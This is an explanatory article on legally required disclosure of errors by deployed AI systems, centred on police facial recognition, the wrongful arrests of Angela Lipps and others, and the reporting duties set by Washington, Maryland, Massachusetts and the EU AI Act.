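# Mandatory disclosure of errors and incidents in deployed AI systems

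## How error disclosure is meant to work

Mandatory error disclosure is a legal duty to report the failures of an AI system already in use. The duty can fall on the developer, the company that builds the system, or on the deployer, the body that uses it in its own work, such as a police force, an employer or a robotaxi operator. Lawmakers have required disclosure of false matches by police facial recognition, complaints of bias, crashes of automated vehicles and, most recently, safety incidents in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

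A developer cannot test in advance for everything that will happen once thousands of people rely on a system, and the person who suffers an error can seldom do anything about its cause. News of the error has to travel from one to the other. The route it takes is the feedback channel, which has six stages:

1. An error occurs.
2. Someone notices it.
3. The error meets the legal definition of something reportable.
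4. Someone files a report.
5. Someone analyses the report or publishes it.
6. Someone corrects the system, or the way people use it.

An error can drop out at any step after the first. If *s*₂ is the share of errors that someone notices, *s*₃ is the share of noticed errors that meet the definition, and so on down the list, then the share of all errors that end in a correction is *s*₂ × *s*₃ × *s*₄ × *s*₅ × *s*₆.

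Because losses compound from stage to stage, the share of errors that lead to a correction shrinks quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 errors and 70% of those reaching each stage get through it. People notice 700 errors, 490 of those meet the definition, deployers file 343, a regulator analyses 240, and 168 lead to a correction. That is only about 17% of the original errors, even though each stage lets most of them through. Making one stage perfect would raise the total only to 24%. A single very bad stage has a much larger effect. If deployers filed 5% of the errors they should, about 1% of all errors would lead to a correction, and no improvement at other stages could raise that figure above 5%.

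The formula simplifies how real channels work. The shares differ by type of error, since a wrongful arrest is harder to overlook than a job application that software wrongly ranked low. Some errors also skip stages, which can happen when a deployer fixes a fault without reporting it or a journalist publicizes one that nobody reported.

### Kinds of report

Mandatory disclosure rules define in law which errors a deployer must report, usually with a deadline and a penalty for failing to do so. Deployers do not have to report errors outside that definition. Voluntary schemes can cover more, including near misses, which are failures that could have caused serious harm but did not. However, their contents depend on who chooses to contribute, and a deployer with a bad record has little reason to.

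Press-based collections need no cooperation from the deployer, but they can include only errors that reporters have already found. The best-known is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of news coverage of harms involving AI. One entry, listed on the database's *Angela Lipps* page, concerns a Tennessee woman whom North Dakota police wrongly linked to a fraud. Its title describes a "purported" error that "reportedly" led to her arrest. Editors who work from news stories and have no access to the police file can't claim much more than that.

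Who receives the report also matters. A published annual count lets voters and journalists compare one agency with another, but it usually leaves out the detail that would explain a particular failure. A regulator can demand that detail, keep it confidential and order changes. The person harmed needs to learn of the error while there is still time to contest its effects. A law can serve any of these recipients without informing the others. In June 2026, for example, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Miles* that prosecutors have to tell a defendant whenever investigators used facial recognition in the case. Lesley (2026) described the ruling in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, written for EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case. The duty covers every use, whether the match was right or wrong. It helps the defendant directly,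 but it would not by itself show how often matches are wrong.

Most laws use the same report both to hold people accountable for errors and to learn from them, but these aims are hard to combine. Accountability requires publicly recording who was at fault and imposing some consequence on them. Learning requires a candid account of what went wrong, including minor slips and near misses, and people are less likely to give one when a lawsuit may follow. A confidential report to a regulator therefore favours learning, while publishing the report favours accountability.

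### How police facial recognition goes wrong

Police facial recognition is a useful case for studying error disclosure because its errors have identifiable victims and the technology is fairly simple to describe. An officer starts with a probe image, a picture of the person police want to identify. Software converts the face into a list of numbers, and developers train it so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. The software then scores the probe's similarity to every face in a database and reports a possible match when a score exceeds a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, which link an image to the wrong person, but makes the system miss more correct matches.

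A search normally returns a list of candidates ranked by score, which a human examiner then compares with the probe. Larger databases produce more false matches. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is *f* and the database holds *N* images of other people, a search will produce about *N* × *f* false matches. At a hypothetical rate of one in a million, a database of 100,000 booking photos would produce a false match in about one search in ten. A database of a billion images would produce about a thousand false matches per search at the same threshold. If the person in the probe is not in the database, every candidate on the list is wrong.

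Nate Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in an interview for A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026), pointed out that even a wrong facial recognition result will look like the suspect. An examiner who checks the result and sees a resemblance has therefore learned very little, because the system selects candidates by resemblance. The same is true when a witness picks the candidate out of a photo line-up, as the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges happened in another arrest. Evidence that has nothing to do with faces, such as phone location or bank records, is a much better test.

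All this describes a search with a stored image, such as a still from a shop's camera. In live facial recognition, a camera scans everyone who walks past and compares each face with a watchlist, and officers nearby stop the people whom the system flags. A false match in that setting is a false alert. Someone whom officers stop by mistake can often reveal the error within minutes by showing who they are. In a stored-image search, a person whose photograph appears on the candidate list does not know that the search took place, and may first hear of it, if at all, after an arrest.

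### The arrest of Angela Lipps

Angela Lipps heard nothing until US marshals came for her. In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake ID defrauded several banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in West Fargo took the photo on a fake ID from a fraud there and ran it through Clearview AI, a commercial service that searches billions of photographs from the internet. The service returned a "potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps", according to a West Fargo police statement quoted in Sottile's CNN report, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. West Fargo passed the result to Fargo detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance photos of the woman at the counter. Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, later acknowledged at a press conference that the photo on a fake ID may not show the person who carries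 it (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026).

Lipps became a suspect after a Fargo detective checked the match by comparing the surveillance video with her social media accounts and driver's licence photo, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). She has since sued, maintaining that her build, facial features and tattoos differ from those of the woman in the video, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). West Fargo had the same match but decided it lacked the evidence to charge anyone in its own case.

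Fargo went ahead, and Zibolski defended the decision by pointing out that a prosecutor and a judge had both reviewed the case for probable cause. But the complaint alleges that the detective, Lucas Heck, never disclosed that the match came from the ID photo, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). It also alleges that police presented the match as a positive identification, though Clearview requires its customers to treat matches as leads, as Fox News' *Grandmother sues after alleged AI facial recognition error* (2026) notes. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, the prosecutor and the judge did not know where the match came from, which was the fact most likely to make them stop.

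Lipps knew from the day of her arrest, 14 July 2025, that something was wrong, because she had never been to North Dakota. Nobody with the power to correct the error asked her. The police chronology in Coen (2026), in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, shows how slowly the news moved:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 14 July 2025 | Officers arrest Lipps in Tennessee |
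| 20 October | Tennessee tells Cass County, which includes Fargo, that it has her extradition waiver |
| 30 October | The Cass County jail books her and notifies the State's Attorney's Office |
| 5 December | The State's Attorney tells a Fargo detective that she is in custody |
| 12 December | Her lawyer tells the State's Attorney of evidence that may clear her |
| 19 December | A detective interviews her for the first time |
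| 23 December | Prosecutors drop the charges |

By the department's own account, Fargo police learned of the arrest 144 days after it happened. This was partly because jail staff, when they book someone, contact the State's Attorney and not the police force that ran the investigation, as Zibolski explained in Flag Family Media's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*. Lipps's lawyers dispute that nobody knew, and told CNN they had seen a 14 July email informing various North Dakota officers of the arrest. The decisive evidence was bank records, obtained by her court-appointed lawyer, that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. She was released twelve days after prosecutors heard about the records.

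Based on the dates, she spent 163 days in jail, or a little over five months, though news reports put it at five months, "nearly six" and six. She was held for 108 days in Tennessee, which matches her own count, and another 55 in North Dakota before her release on 24 December. It is less clear how much of that time was due to the facial recognition result. In her complaint, she acknowledges that Tennessee was resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter while it held her, and Fargo police told CNN they could not determine what had kept her in Tennessee so long.

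It seems that no one had to report the error. North Dakota's lawmakers passed several laws on deepfakes in 2025 but did not address AI more generally, according to MultiState's *North Dakota* overview of AI policy. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) counts fifteen other states that had limited police use of facial recognition by the end of 2024. The federal government lacks clear, binding standards for police use, as Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades* points out. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to give defendants material evidence in their favour, but in this case the defence gave the prosecution the evidence that mattered.

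Even under a state reporting law, the case might have been hard to classify. The published accounts do not establish whose face was on the fake ID. If it was a stranger's, Clearview produced a false match. If the fraudster had copied a picture of Lipps, the software linked the photo to the right woman and the police drew the wrong conclusion, so a law that counted only false matches would not cover the wrongful arrest. Nor would a law that counted only confirmed errors, because the judge dismissed the charges without prejudice, which leaves prosecutors free to bring them again, and Zibolski was still saying in March 2026 that police did not know who was involved.

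With no official report, the case became public when Matt Henson, a journalist at the Fargo broadcaster WDAY, obtained records and broke the story. Other outlets had picked it up by 13 March 2026, eight months after the arrest and eleven weeks after the charges were dropped (Gall, 2026, *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error*). Zibolski told Flag Family Media that he had not known about the case until press inquiries began, and that he did not believe his department had made mistakes. On 19 March he learned that the search had used only the ID photo. Five days later he admitted errors and apologised to the community, though not to Lipps. He also said that Fargo's leadership had been unaware of West Fargo's facial recognition system, although city purchasing records cited in Atlas of Surveillance's *West Fargo Police Department* entry show a $1,000 payment to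 Clearview in 2020.

The chief moved from denial to admission because of a fact that had been available to his own detectives and their neighbours since the previous summer. The dismissal in December ended Lipps's custody but did not prompt anyone senior to ask how she had become a suspect. A duty to report the dismissed case and the source of the match might have forced that question three months sooner. It would not have shortened her 163 days in custody, because the department did not yet know it had an error to report.

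Zibolski then barred his officers from using other departments' facial recognition, and the force issued a formal policy on 25 March. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) treats every result as an investigative lead and forbids arrests based solely on one. Officers should submit all the probe images from an incident, which addresses the mistake in this case, and must record what else they did to confirm an identity. A supervisor has to review the evidence before it goes to a prosecutor. The commander of the investigations division should also review all uses and case outcomes each month, so someone senior now has a reasonable chance of learning about a similar failure. However, the policy does not require anyone to report a false match to the public, a regulator or the person it implicated.

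No one has corrected the record on Lipps either. Fargo's interim chief, Travis Stefonowicz, acknowledged in a statement to A&E Crime + Investigation that the original investigation "could have been more complete", but said prosecutors might still refile the charges. Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million on 15 September 2026. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that, according to her lawyer Dane DeKrey, her legal team had asked for a specific admission that she took no part in the fraud and had not received one.

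## What facial recognition laws require agencies to report

North Dakota did not require the Fargo police to report, but several other governments have created reporting duties. Washington State's is among the most detailed. In MRSC's *New Regulations for the Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, a guide for the state's local governments, Flannary Collins described the 2020 law as the first state law of its kind. The law is now codified in the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*. It applies to state and local agencies, including police forces, but not to private companies that use the technology.

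The law requires an agency to produce an accountability report before it develops, buys or uses a facial recognition service. The agency first files a notice of intent with its "legislative authority". For a police force this is usually the city or county council, and for a state agency it is the Technology Services Board. The agency then takes public comments on the report and holds at least three community meetings. It must publish the final version at least 90 days before it starts using the service, and update it every two years. It must consult the public again before using the service for a new purpose.

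### What the accountability report covers

Much of the report describes the system: its vendor and version, the data it takes in, who may use it and for what, and how long the agency keeps the results. Only a few of the required items concern errors.

One required disclosure is information on the service's "rate of false matches." The agency must also explain how it will address error rates above one percent, if someone has determined those rates independently. The chapter does not define either rate, and the result depends heavily on what the agency divides by. The software in the earlier example, with a false match rate of one in a million, has a rate of 0.0001% per comparison, far below one percent. But if the rate is the share of searches that return at least one wrong person, it is roughly 10% for a database of 100,000 images. An agency could truthfully report either figure. The per-comparison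 reading makes the one percent limit almost meaningless for database searches, since software at exactly that limit would return about 1,000 wrong faces per search of a database of 100,000.

The agency must also describe potential effects on protected groups, privacy and civil liberties, and what it will do to reduce those effects. These are predictions, which an agency can make without having run any searches.

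The report must set out how the agency will receive and respond to feedback from people affected by the service and from the wider community. The agency does not have to disclose the number or content of the complaints it receives, so its update two years later could be the same whether it had received fifty complaints or none.

Under a separate provision, an agency that wants to buy a service must require vendors to disclose "any complaints or reports of bias" about it. This is the part of the law most likely to alert one deployer to another's error, but it applies when the agency is buying, so it does not clearly cover later complaints. A vendor can pass on only what it has heard, and nothing in the chapter obliges a police force to tell its vendor about a false match. It is also unclear whether "of bias" applies to complaints as well as reports. If it does, a vendor could leave out a wrongful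 arrest in which nobody alleged bias.

The chapter also does not expressly require the agency to publish what the vendor discloses. The state's privacy office takes a slightly broader view in its training slides, Washington State's *Facial Recognition* (2023), which list vendor disclosures alongside the impacts an accountability report should cover.

### Independent testing

In Washington, an agency that deploys a service must also require the provider to offer a technical connection, such as an application programming interface (API), that lets independent testers submit images and measure the results. The tests can cover overall accuracy and "unfair performance differences" between groups defined by characteristics such as race, skin tone, gender, age or disability. If testers find a material difference, the provider has 90 days from receiving the results to develop and implement a plan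 to reduce it. The testers must give the provider enough of their data and method to reproduce the finding in full.

The 90-day duty is the only provision in the chapter that requires anyone to fix the software when there is evidence of an error. But no one has to run a test, and the chapter provides no money for one. It does not define "material" or require testers to publish their results. The duty also covers only differences between groups, so a service that performed equally badly for every group would not trigger it.

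This kind of test measures how the software handles a chosen set of photographs, not what officers do with the results. The Fargo detectives went wrong partly because they misunderstood which photograph West Fargo had searched, and testing the software through an API would not have uncovered that misunderstanding.

### The exemption for older contracts

An agency using a service that was under contract on 1 July 2021, when Washington's law took effect, does not have to produce an accountability report until it renews or extends the contract. The law exempts these contracts only from its section on notices, accountability reports and vendor disclosures. The duties on testing, training, human review and disclosure to defendants still apply, although the Security Industry Association's *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* describes the exemption as covering the law's mandates generally.

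The exemption let agencies that already used facial recognition in 2021 wait longest before reporting anything, even though they had the most experience of its errors. The chapter sets no final date for them to comply, so the delay depends on the length of each contract.

Other exemptions cover whole systems. The chapter does not apply to the Washington State Department of Licensing's *Facial recognition* programme, which checks licence photos to find people who hold a second identity. It also exempts systems that federal rules require and systems that agencies run with federal partners to check travellers at airports and seaports, but an agency that uses either kind must tell its legislative authority.

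### The annual report that Washington dropped

The bill that became chapter 43.386 originally required a second report, on actual use. According to the Association of Washington Cities' *Bill establishing facial recognition regulations receives a hearing* (2020), agencies would have had to publish each year how they used the service, whether they had followed their own safeguards, and any violations or complaints. They would also have had to hold community meetings on the report within 60 days.

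The association objected to more than one report and lobbied for a single annual one. In February, Swanson and Ewing's *Changes to facial recognition fails to bring relief for local government* (2020) still described the bill as a burden on the association's members. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) records that some opponents told senators the reporting requirements would deter agencies from using the technology. The Senate nevertheless kept the annual report in the version it passed, including a duty to disclose "any known or reasonably suspected violations" of the accountability report. Agencies would have sent the annual report to the state's privacy office.

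The House then added a means of enforcement by letting individuals sue an agency for a court order to follow the law and requiring courts to award legal fees to plaintiffs who won, according to the Association of Washington Cities' *House passes amended facial recognition bill with private right of action added* (2020). The association urged cities to lobby against it. The Senate refused the House's changes, and both chambers passed a text only after two rounds of conference negotiations. Representative Debra Entenman, who had sponsored a bill for a three-year moratorium, called the result "a sensible compromise" in a statement from the Washington House Democrats.

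The compromise omits the annual report and the right to sue, neither of which appears in the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) or in the chapter itself. The staff list of House amendments does not mention removing the annual report, so negotiators probably dropped it in conference. The cities got the single recurring report they had asked for, but it describes plans every two years instead of recounting each year what had happened.

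The final law did keep a few duties that concern actual use. Agencies must tell criminal defendants before trial that they used facial recognition on them. Each January, judges report on the warrants they granted or refused for facial recognition surveillance, and agencies that applied for such warrants summarise the demographics of the people named in them. Those reports cover people whom police wanted to track, but not ordinary searches of stored images, the kind that led to Lipps. Agencies must also keep records of use good enough "to facilitate public reporting and auditing", a phrase that the Senate bill had paired with the annual report. The final law kept this record-keeping duty but dropped most of the public reporting that the records were meant to support.

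The chapter sets no fine for failing to report and assigns no one to inspect reports or reject poor ones. A legislative authority must post the accountability reports it receives. A resident who wanted to force an agency to file one would need grounds in another law.

### What agencies have filed

State agencies send their notices and reports to the Technology Services Board, which must post them, according to WaTech's *Facial Recognition* page. The board is part of WaTech, the state's technology agency.

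In August 2023, WaTech's director, Kehoe (2023), announced in *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents* that the agency was planning a new log-in system for state services, which might give residents the option to verify their identity by face or voice. Kehoe promised to follow chapter 43.386 if WaTech went ahead with facial recognition. No accountability report to the board is known, for this project or any other.

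This does not show that state agencies are breaking the law, since some may not use facial recognition and others may have exemptions or old contracts. Police forces would not appear in the board's files, because they report to their own councils. The law creates no central list, so anyone counting the forces that had complied would need to search the websites of councils across the state. Even then, they could not tell a force that had nothing to report from one that had ignored the duty.

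A requirement similar to the abandoned annual report reappeared at Seattle's airport and cruise terminals, where US Customs and Border Protection uses facial recognition to check arriving passengers. The Port of Seattle's *Federal Use of Biometrics at Port Facilities for Traveler Functions Policy* (2021) commits the port to an annual report on the federal system. The report should include known or suspected violations, complaints, accuracy figures by demographic group and customer survey results. However, the port does not run the system and can publish only information that has been approved and is publicly available. Its web page *How do I know that facial recognition is being used properly* still gives December 2021 as the due date for the first report, so it is unclear whether the port ever published one.

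### Reporting in Maryland, Massachusetts and the European Union

Maryland, like Virginia, requires police to report each year on their use of the technology. Under *Maryland Code, Criminal Procedure § 2-510* (FindLaw, 2025), each agency must publish its number of searches, the type of crime involved in each, and the number of possible matches that "led to further investigative action". It must also report the age, race and gender of the people matched, if government records contain them, and any data breaches or unauthorised uses. A state office then compiles the figures by agency for the governor and legislature.

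Maryland also has some of the enforcement that Washington dropped. The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024) act lets anyone sue a police force to make it comply and requires each force to audit its own compliance every year. The audits are not public, but prosecutors, public defenders and the attorney general can ask for them.

None of Maryland's figures shows whether a match was correct. If police there arrested the wrong person for a robbery because of a false match, the annual report would count one search and one match that led to further action, just as it would if they had arrested the robber. A search like the one that led to Lipps might well have to be reported as an unauthorised use, because Maryland limits facial recognition to a list of mostly violent crimes, and bank fraud is not on it. Even then, the force would not have to disclose that it had jailed the wrong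 woman.

Massachusetts publishes details of individual facial recognition searches. Police can request a search only with a court order or in an emergency, and must send the details to the state's public safety office every quarter. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists 45 requests made between September 2023 and September 2024, with the date, the requesting officer, the suspected crime and the number of matches. Fourteen searches returned one potential match each. Three of those were attempts to identify a dead person, and the other eleven came from investigations into crimes ranging from cheque fraud to homicide. The table has no column showing whether any of the eleven matches was correct.

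The Massachusetts law does require "data detailing the individual characteristics included in the facial recognition request", which might have provided demographic information. In all 45 rows, the only entry is that photos were submitted with the request. The office's reading of this obscure phrase may be defensible, but the entries are useless for checking whether errors fall more heavily on one group. The report also describes 37 requests under court orders and "the other seven" as emergencies, for a total of 44, but the table lists eight emergencies.

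Like Washington's, the Massachusetts law is a weakened version of a more ambitious proposal. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, the governor struck out stronger rules in 2020 and later signed weaker ones. In October 2025, a committee backed a replacement, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025).

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for live facial recognition and for searches of stored images, which Article 26 covers. Under Article 26, police must document each search in the case file and show that record to the national market surveillance and data protection authorities on request. They must also send those authorities an annual report on their use of the system, leaving out sensitive operational data. The Act does not require anyone to publish this report. It also does not specify what the report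 should contain, so police do not have to include false matches under the Act, though a national authority could ask for them.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition except in narrow circumstances. Police must notify national authorities each time they use it, and those authorities report annually to the European Commission, according to the Commission's *Recital 36* page. The Commission then publishes aggregated figures. Its template for national authorities must include the number of decisions on authorisation requests and their results, so the published figures should at least show how often police sought permission.

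These reports have had little time to produce any information. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) said that Article 5 had applied since February 2025, but that its enforcement rules would not start until August 2026. The Article 26 duties were also due to start then, though the Commission had proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest and negotiations were continuing. National governments told the Commission that they had little concrete data on how the bans were working. The Commission consulted AI incident databases for evidence of harm.

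The table compares what each law requires. Exposure means how much a system is used, such as the number of searches run or faces scanned. Dividing errors by exposure gives the error rate.

| | Washington | Maryland | Massachusetts | EU, stored images | EU, live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed false matches | No; expected rate only | No | No | Not specified | Not specified |
| Complaints | Procedure for receiving them; vendors disclose theirs to buyers | No | No | Not specified | Not specified |
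| Demographic data | Predicted effects; people named in surveillance warrant applications | People matched, if records show it | "Individual characteristics" in the request | Not specified | Not specified |
| Exposure | Surveillance warrants only | Number of searches | Every reported search | Annual report on use, contents not specified | Each use notified; authorisation decisions counted |
| Who publishes | The agency and its legislative authority | Each police force | State public safety office | No one has to | European Commission, in aggregate |

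The exposure figures are not directly comparable, because a Maryland search involves one probe image, while a single authorised use of live recognition could scan thousands of passers-by. Even a complete count of authorisations would therefore not be enough to calculate a false alert rate.

### Forecasts and records

Washington's accountability report is almost entirely a forecast of how well a system should perform. An agency can write this forecast from laboratory tests or the vendor's own figures before it has run a search. Maryland and Massachusetts publish records of actual use, but these do not distinguish correct matches from false ones.

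A forecast of errors can help a council decide whether to buy a system, and the agency can later compare actual results with it. If an agency predicted one false match in every ten searches and then found three in ten, it would know to look for a cause, such as poor probe images or a threshold set too low. Washington requires the forecast but not the later count of errors. Maryland and Massachusetts require agencies to count searches but not errors, so agencies there could not make the comparison either.

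None of these laws expressly requires a record of whether a match was right, which is the only kind of record that can work as feedback on the system's errors. A confirmed false match generally stops at the third of the six stages an error has to pass through, because it does not meet the definition of anything reportable. Even an agency that completes every required field can leave the error out.

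Some provisions come close to requiring agencies to report errors. Washington's vendor disclosures can include real errors, but only if a customer has complained. Its updates, due every two years, could include what an agency has learned from use, if the agency chose to add it. Massachusetts already publishes a row for each search and would need to add only one column, showing whether the match proved correct. The State Police run the searches there, often for local forces, so they would have to get the answer from the detective who made the request. This would be little work for eleven matches a year, provided the detective finds out whether the match was correct.

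## How a false match comes to light

A police force can report only the false matches it knows about. After a search of stored images, a false match comes to light only if someone checks the lead well enough to expose the error.

Many wrong leads never get that far. A detective may look up a candidate, see that he lives a thousand miles away and move on. The file will then show a search and no arrest, as it would if the right man had left town or the detective had run out of time. West Fargo's police dropped the Angela Lipps lead in much this way. Dropping a wrong lead is good police work, but the detective has little reason to record the match as an error.

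Missed matches are even harder to find. If the culprit's photo is in the database and the software fails to return it, the detective sees an empty result or a list of other people. A search for someone who isn't in the database looks the same. Police would learn of the miss only if they caught the culprit some other way and then went back to the old search.

### The arithmetic of recorded errors

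The number of errors that an agency records is

*R* = *N* × *e* × *d*

where *N* is the number of searches, *e* is the share of searches that give police the wrong person as a lead, and *d* is the chance that someone checks a wrong lead, recognises the error and logs it. The agency knows *N* and *R*. It usually knows neither *e* nor *d*, and it can't work out one without the other.

Suppose two agencies each run 1,000 searches. The careful one uses only clear probe images, so 5% of its searches produce a wrong lead. Its detectives check every lead, find 80% of the errors, and log all the errors they find. The careless agency accepts blurry stills, and 20% of its searches produce a wrong lead. Its detectives check half of these wrong leads, find half of the errors in the leads they check, and log one in five of the errors they find. Its *d* is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5%.

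| | Careful agency | Careless agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong leads | 50 | 200 |
| Chance of detecting and logging each one | 80% | 5% |
| Recorded errors | 40 | 10 |
| Apparent error rate | 4% | 1% |
| True error rate | 5% | 20% |

The careless agency makes four times as many errors but reports a quarter as many. If it raised its *d* to 50%, its recorded errors would rise from 10 to 100. A newspaper could accurately report a tenfold increase even though the software was no worse, and an agency that expects such coverage has a reason not to look for errors.

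Laboratory tests don't supply the missing *e*. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told *The Washington Post* that the software performs almost perfectly on clear comparison photos. But nobody has independently tested it the way police use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer picking one candidate from a list, according to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*. An agency could estimate *e* by reopening a random sample of old searches, but it often couldn't establish who was in the picture because many of the crimes remain unsolved.

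### Two arrests in the Jacksonville area

Police in and around Jacksonville, Florida, have arrested at least two men on leads that officers failed to rule out, whatever checks they made. In the first case, officers in neighbouring Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a 12-year-old girl at a fast-food restaurant. They asked the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office for help, and its facial recognition search returned Robert Dillon as a 93% match, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*.

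Dillon lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. The suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, and a search of licence plate readers found no sign of Dillon's car near it. Police left these facts out of their application for an arrest warrant, according to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), a page about the lawsuit it filed on Dillon's behalf.

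The application included a photo line-up, but the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that officers showed it to a witness who had not seen the incident. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that the match was the key evidence police used against Dillon's alibi. It also reports the complaint's allegation that police never showed any photographs to the girl, the one person likely to recognize the man, so she had no chance to rule Dillon out.

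Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, nine months after the incident, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. Police already had the evidence pointing away from him before the arrest.

Dillon's record has since been wiped, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026). This is fair to Dillon, but it makes the error harder to count, because an arrest followed by a dismissal is one of the few traces a false match leaves in official files. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another Jacksonville case, in which a judge ordered the authorities to expunge the arrest of a 38-year-old father it calls "Nick". At least one police report survived the order. If the authorities had fully complied, an auditor searching the sheriff's files for false matches might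 have found nothing.

On 2 April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car from a stranger he had met in a grocery store car park, and later learned that it was stolen. A deputy used surveillance video and a fake Georgia ID to match the seller to Jalil Richardson with a score of 85%, according to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. He spent 33 days in jail there and another 53 in Jacksonville (Lancaster, 2026, *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail*), and lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

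*Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (Action News Jax, 2026) reports that prosecutors cited two eyewitnesses as well as the match. The sheriff's office told the outlet that the victim had identified Richardson again at a court hearing, and that facial recognition was "certainly not the only tool" behind the arrest. But eyewitnesses are a weak check on a facial recognition match, because the software selects people who look like the suspect. Richardson's lawyer exposed the error with timesheets showing that Richardson was at work in North Carolina when the car was sold. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026.

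The sheriff's office could describe this as a mistake by witnesses, which would be partly true, and record no facial recognition error. If a reporting law lets the deployer decide what caused a wrongful arrest, some cases will go unreported this way.

The scores probably made both leads look stronger than they were. A score of 93% does not mean there is a 93% chance the two images show the same person. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said he would probably kick an officer "out of my office" for offering a facial recognition hit as probable cause, according to the Kiowa County Press article *Law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*.

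The Dillon search used FACES, a database system run by the sheriff of Pinellas County, on the other side of the state. In 2016, researchers at Georgetown Law found that the Pinellas office did not audit searches. When asked whether his office checked searches for misuse, Sheriff Bob Gualtieri replied "No, not really", according to Wired's *Wrongful Arrest Exposes Failures in One of the Oldest Police Face-Recognition Tools*. An audit for misuse would not necessarily find false matches, but it would require someone to open the files. It is also unclear which of the three agencies should have counted the error: the one that ran the database, the one that ran the search or the one that sought the warrant.

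### The count of known wrongful arrests

In June 2026, the ACLU put the number of people whom US police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition at 15 (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*). Most of them appear in Yu and Wessler's April list in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, which names 14 people, including Dillon and Lipps. Richardson's case became public soon afterwards.

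The list covers arrests that are "publicly known", which tends to mean that the person sued, found a determined lawyer or spoke to a reporter. A case can take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma in June 2021 for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. She spent six months in jail. Her case appeared on the list in April 2026, almost five years after the arrest.

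Her case also shows how an agency's records can miss an error. A bank investigator sent a photo of the suspect to an email list for police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that facial recognition was involved, but not who had run the search. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her. In this account, none of the three forces had run its own search, so counting each force's searches would have missed the error. Two of them may not have known there was a facial recognition result to check.

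In January 2025, *The Washington Post* counted eight wrongful arrests. The ACLU's list now includes eleven people whom police had arrested before that date, so the newspaper's count missed at least three. Because cases can take time to come to light, the small number from the past year or two is weak evidence that police are making fewer mistakes.

The ACLU's list is incomplete even for public cases. It leaves out Jason Vernau, whom police in Miami arrested after a misidentification, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. It also leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024, and it predates the reporting on "Nick". Adding these three would bring the total to 18, although the ACLU may have reasons to classify some of them differently.

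The count of 15 or 18 wrongful arrests since 2019 is a minimum because it includes only errors that became news, and nobody knows how far below the true figure it lies. It is good evidence that wrongful arrests happen and of how they happen, but not of how often. Supporters of the technology called an early case from Detroit an isolated mistake. The known arrests are a tiny share of all searches, given that Miami's police alone ran 2,500 in about four years, but that share leaves out any wrongful arrests that went unreported.

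### Telling the defendant

The person under arrest is often best placed to detect a false match, because she knows where she was at the time of the crime and has a stronger reason than anyone to prove it. But she may not know why police suspected her.

The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) examined how often police tell defendants that they used facial recognition. Its reporters asked more than 100 departments for records, and 30 supplied reports and warrants covering over 1,000 cases. They then searched court files and contacted defendants and their lawyers. The vast majority of those they reached did not know that police had used the technology. In their reports, officers wrote that they had identified suspects "through investigative means", or credited a witness or an officer. In Coral Springs, Florida, each search result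 came with a request that officers not document the lead.

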